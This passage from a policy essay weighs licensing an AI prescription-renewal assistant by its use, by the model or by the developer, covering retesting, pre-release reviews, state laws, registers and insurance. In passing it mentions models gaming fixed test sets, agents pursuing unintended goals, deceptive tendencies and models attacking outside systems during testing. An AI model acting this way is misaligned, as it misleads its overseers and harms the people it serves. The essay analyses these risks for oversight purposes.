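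The comparison shows only that the new version is not much worse than the previous one. Four updates that each lower accuracy by half a percentage point could all pass a test with a tolerance of one point, yet together they would lower accuracy by two points. So the regulator should also have each version compared with the one it originally licensed, for as long as that one can still be run.

### A model that changes every quarter

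The clinic needs about 30,000 renewals without a dangerous error to show that it meets its limit. Suppose it has grown and now handles 200 renewals a day, or 18,000 in 90 days. If the developer replaces the model every quarter, and each model has to qualify from scratch on results from the field, no model will be in use long enough to qualify.

| Renewals per day | Days to reach 30,000 | Days left before the next model |
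|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | None |
| 400 | 75 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 5,000 (25 clinics that pool results) | 6 | 84 |

Pooling makes field evidence practical, but only if the 25 clinics use the same deployment and have similar patients. Someone must also check every renewal.

Retesting can take much less work than this. The clinic could keep 30,000 old requests and run each new version on them overnight. If the new version gave a different answer from the old one on 3% of them, a pharmacist would have 900 cases to judge. At two minutes each, that would take about 30 hours instead of 1,000. The clinic could also reuse the demand profiles, because the difficulty of a request does not depend on which model answers it. If none of the 900 changes created a dangerous renewal, the update would add fewer than one dangerous renewal per 10,000 requests. But the old version might already be close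 to that rate, so the total could reach two in 10,000. A regulator who wanted to keep the original limit would need a larger test.

Tests that reuse stored requests or fixed questions are weakest at catching failures that nobody has seen before. If the new version asks a patient a different question, the stored requests do not contain her answer. Developers may also learn to pass a test that never changes, and Balachandran notes that fixed test sets become less useful with repeated use. The clinical model in *SafeTune* would have passed a retest of medical knowledge.

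Running both versions on live requests is a better defence because the pharmacist sees every disagreement, including kinds no tester thought of. It still misses errors the two versions share and failures that depend on a rare cue.

A model could reasonably keep its licence after a small update on evidence of this sort. For an entirely new model, the regulator could require the assistant to return to recommending renewals for the first 3,000 requests, with a clinician carefully checking each one. At 200 requests a day, this would take 15 days and have a 95% chance of revealing any dangerous failure that occurs at least once in 1,000 requests, provided the clinician recognises it. Rarer failures would be found only through reports from all the clinics that use the model.

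## Licensing the use, the model or the developer

When a developer releases a new model, the clinics that adopt it have to repeat some of their tests. Checking the model once before release, or regulating the company that makes it, might be simpler, but whether either would work depends on where the danger comes from.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends mostly on how and where people use a model. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may look like an ordinary note about a deadline, because the harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences outside the model,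 such as software that scans incoming mail.

The same reasoning supports licensing by use. Renewing lisinopril for 90 days is right for one patient and dangerous for another. A regulator who examines only the model doesn't know which records it will receive, what its login will allow it to do or whether a clinician will check its decisions.

But the essay is mainly about misuse, which licences do little to stop because a scammer won't apply for one. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument is weaker for accidents, and they accept that studying models makes sense when people rely too much on flawed medical advice. A model that can't identify the risk of taking ibuprofen with lisinopril is a poor choice for any clinic.

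### Dangers that travel with the model

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. The case for controlling the model is strongest for abilities that are dangerous in many settings. A model that can break into computer networks keeps that ability when a clinic uses it for prescriptions, and a criminal can use the same model elsewhere.

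In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) compares general-purpose models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through rules for appliances. Regulators used to be able to see who was using AI systems and why, because most systems did one job for an identifiable business. EU lawmakers first built the AI Act around uses and added requirements for generative models only after ChatGPT appeared.

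Controlling one model may only delay harmful use. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) warns that there is no foolproof way to stop people using models for harm, and that rival frontier models are probably no more than a few months behind the leader.

### Checking models before release

The United States now has something close to a licence for models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out using this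 part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and its public version, Fable 5. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Lawfare. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company received approval for a broad release on 8 July.

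Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that these steps together amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different political starting point. The description seems fair, since the government has in effect refused permission, attached conditions and granted approval. But it has not published its framework. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Without seeing the standard, developers can't prepare evidence for it and the public can't tell whether officials are favouring one company over another. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure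 and review by the courts.

Even a well-run version would do little for the clinic's patients, because a test of hacking ability would not show whether a model notices that a patient has fainted. Withdrawing a model also stops its safe uses. If the clinic's assistant had run on Fable 5 and handled 200 requests a day, the 18 days of export controls would have sent about 3,600 requests back to clinicians, even though nobody had found a problem with the renewals.

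Deciding which models to check is also hard. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why training compute was already failing as a proxy for capability. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Models like it also perform better when they use more computing power to answer a question, which a measure of training compute doesn't count.

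The June order avoids this problem by measuring an ability directly, which works only for dangers that someone knows how to test for. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect dangerous properties to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess, so a check just before release may come too late.

### Duties on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. The rules could then cover activities that can't be detected by testing a finished model, such as how a company protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. They don't propose this for narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, and they still allow for some rules about models and uses.

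Three American states have passed laws of roughly this kind. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises California's and New York's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

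These laws mostly let developers decide what their safety frameworks contain. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments. An auditor could therefore find that a company had kept its promises even if those promises were too weak. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

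According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI has proposed turning the three state laws into a federal law that would override state rules. Another option is a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. The two main objections, according to Lawfare, are that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would be stifling.

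Rules for developers can cover harm that occurs before anyone deploys a model, including during testing, which a licence for clinical use would not. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without enough safeguards or monitoring. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's models and agents.

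The table compares the three approaches on events that could involve the clinic's model.

| Event | Licence for the clinic's use | Review of the model before release | Duties on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant renews a drug for a patient who has fainted | Tests, referral rules and incident reports address it directly | A hacking test would miss it | Probably too small to count as a critical incident |
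| The clinic gives the assistant a login that can change doses | Breaks the licence | Happens after the review | Outside the developer's control |
| A criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital | No effect, since the criminal has no licence to lose | Could delay release or limit access | Could require a plan for preventing it |
| The model attacks outside systems during the developer's own tests | No effect | May come too late | Could require precautions and a report |

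To cover all four events, a regulator would need more than one approach. Hadfield's proposal for a national register of advanced models could connect these approaches. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained a model, what tests they ran and what risks they knew about, but they wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that someone is allowed to work. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration.

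The clinic's software might check the register before each renewal and send the request to a clinician if the model was suspended. This would quickly stop all clinics from using a flawed model, but they would all need clinicians to take over at the same time.

### What licensing by use would cost

Licensing by use could require many licences for the same model. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same assistant and each spends 1,000 hours of pharmacists' time checking 30,000 renewals, for a total of a million hours. A clinic with 12,000 renewals a year, at two minutes each, could save at most 400 hours a year. It would need at least two and a half years to save the time it spent checking, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

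Sharing the evidence would remove most of this work. The supplier could run the large test once, and each clinic could spend 20 hours checking 600 of its own renewals. The total would be 21,000 hours, about 2% of the original, and a clinic could make up its 20 hours in under three weeks. However, the local check is weak, because even 600 renewals without a dangerous error would show only that the clinic's rate was probably below 1 in 200. If the clinic's patients were unusual enough to triple the rate from 1 to 3 in 10,000, the check would almost certainly miss it. Pooled incident reports would have to detect such differences.

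Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules on how AI is used can put customers off, and so burden developers as much as rules on models. Shared evidence reduces that problem but can't remove it, because somebody still has to describe the clinic's setting, test its logins and keep the records up to date.

The cost of evidence also favours large firms. At $150 an hour, the shared test costs $150,000. A supplier with 1,000 clinics can recover that by charging each one $150, but a supplier with ten would have to charge each $15,000. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, lists regulatory barriers that unintentionally favour scale as one of the forces concentrating the AI market. New York can exempt small developers by setting a revenue threshold. A medical regulator can't easily do the same, since a small supplier's mistake harms a patient as much as a large one's. The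 regulator could instead pay for a common set of private test cases and charge suppliers according to how many clinics they serve, though it would have to keep replacing the cases as they leaked.

Several regulators may share responsibility for one assistant, or none may accept it. If the clinic's assistant offers a patient a loan to pay for her tablets, the medical regulator may assume that a financial regulator has checked the offer, while the financial regulator may never have heard of the assistant. A general chatbot she uses at home may have no sector regulator. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's role in overseeing frontier AI by law, since the agencies have very different functions. Defining the medical and financial regulators' roles by law would help here too. The clinic's licence could also forbid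 the assistant from offering loans, which would be easier than coordinating two regulators.

Delay can harm patients too. Suppose clinic staff make three dangerous renewals in every 10,000 and the assistant would make one. Across 12 million renewals a year, each year of delay would mean 2,400 extra dangerous renewals. If the assistant would instead make five in 10,000, each year of delay would prevent 2,400. A regulator who doesn't know which case is true shouldn't treat waiting as the safe choice, and has good reason to allow small supervised trials early.

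Insurance might help clinics begin using the assistant sooner. At a rate of one dangerous renewal in 10,000, the clinic with 12,000 renewals a year would have about 1.2 a year. If one in 20 of those led to a claim of $500,000, the expected cost would be $30,000 a year. If the insurer feared that the rate was really 1 in 1,000, it would expect a cost of $300,000. The assistant saves at most $60,000 of staff time, so the clinic could afford a premium based on the first figure but not the second, and good evidence for the lower rate would save it money.

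Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations may not use AI agents at all if they can't manage or insure against strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. But insurance pays only when someone connects the injury to the assistant, which is often hard with a wrong prescription. A shared flaw could also lead to claims from 1,000 clinics in the same year, and an insurer might refuse to cover that risk.

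Open-weight models create a different difficulty because developers lose control of them once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A regulator can't recall the copies. American law may also limit what the government can do before publication. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only limited ways to regulate these models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme for them.

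This is a bigger problem for controlling the model than for controlling its use. A medical regulator can still forbid the clinic from using an open-weight model to issue renewals, because the clinic has an address, a bank account and licensed staff. The regulator can do nothing about a person who runs the same model at home.

### Is an AI system like a licensed professional?

A medical licence allows a doctor to do far more than examiners have seen her do. They test a sample of her knowledge and assume that someone who has learned that much medicine can manage most of the rest. They also expect her to recognise when a case is beyond her and to ask for help.

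Neither assumption is safe for a language model, because its competence is uneven and it makes mistakes confidently. So the clinic's licence has to list 40 drugs, while a doctor's licence can leave much of this to her judgement.

Hadfield and Koh, who raise the possibility of occupational licences for AI agents, also give reasons to doubt the comparison with human workers. Language models sometimes make economic choices much as people do, but researchers know little about whether the models have stable beliefs or preferences. Developers can't be sure that an agent is pursuing the goal they intended. An agent's good conduct in an examination is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere than a person's would be.

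Hadfield notes that registration lets the state penalise professionals by taking away their right to practise. A doctor has a career to lose, but there is no good reason to assume that the threat of suspension would make a model more careful, so the penalty has to fall on the clinic, the supplier or the developer.

Aviation may offer a better comparison. Lovén distinguishes a pilot's certificate, which is a general qualification, from a type rating, which covers a particular type of aircraft. A domain-restricted licence is like a type rating held without a pilot's certificate. A review of the underlying model could fill part of that gap by checking for dangerous abilities or a tendency to deceive, but it couldn't establish general competence as a pilot's certificate does.

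Lovén's own proposals are mostly about people and how they work with AI. One is a narrow credential for a particular AI-assisted workflow, and another would make its holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs. At the clinic, a pharmacist might qualify to supervise automated renewals but not automated diagnosis. These arrangements would help with the common problem of a reviewer who approves everything, if she has enough time to check what she signs. Lovén acknowledges that nobody has systematically worked out how to apply them in medicine or law.

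In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose certificates for individual instances of an agent, where an instance is one running copy with its own user, tools and memory. Two copies of the same model may deserve different treatment if one can only read records and the other can issue prescriptions. A certificate could state which tools an instance has, what data it collects and how much autonomy its owner has authorised. The issuer could revoke the certificate.

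A pharmacy's computer could then check the certificate before accepting a renewal, and refuse if the drug was outside the assistant's list or the regulator had revoked the certificate. This would add a safeguard that the clinic doesn't control, and it would still work if the clinic had set up its own software badly. But it is much easier to certify which tools an agent has than how it will behave, so the certificate wouldn't show that a permitted renewal was wise. Chan and colleagues also caution that identifiers for agents are useful only if other parties recognise them. A patient could take a refused prescription to a pharmacy that didn't check certificates.
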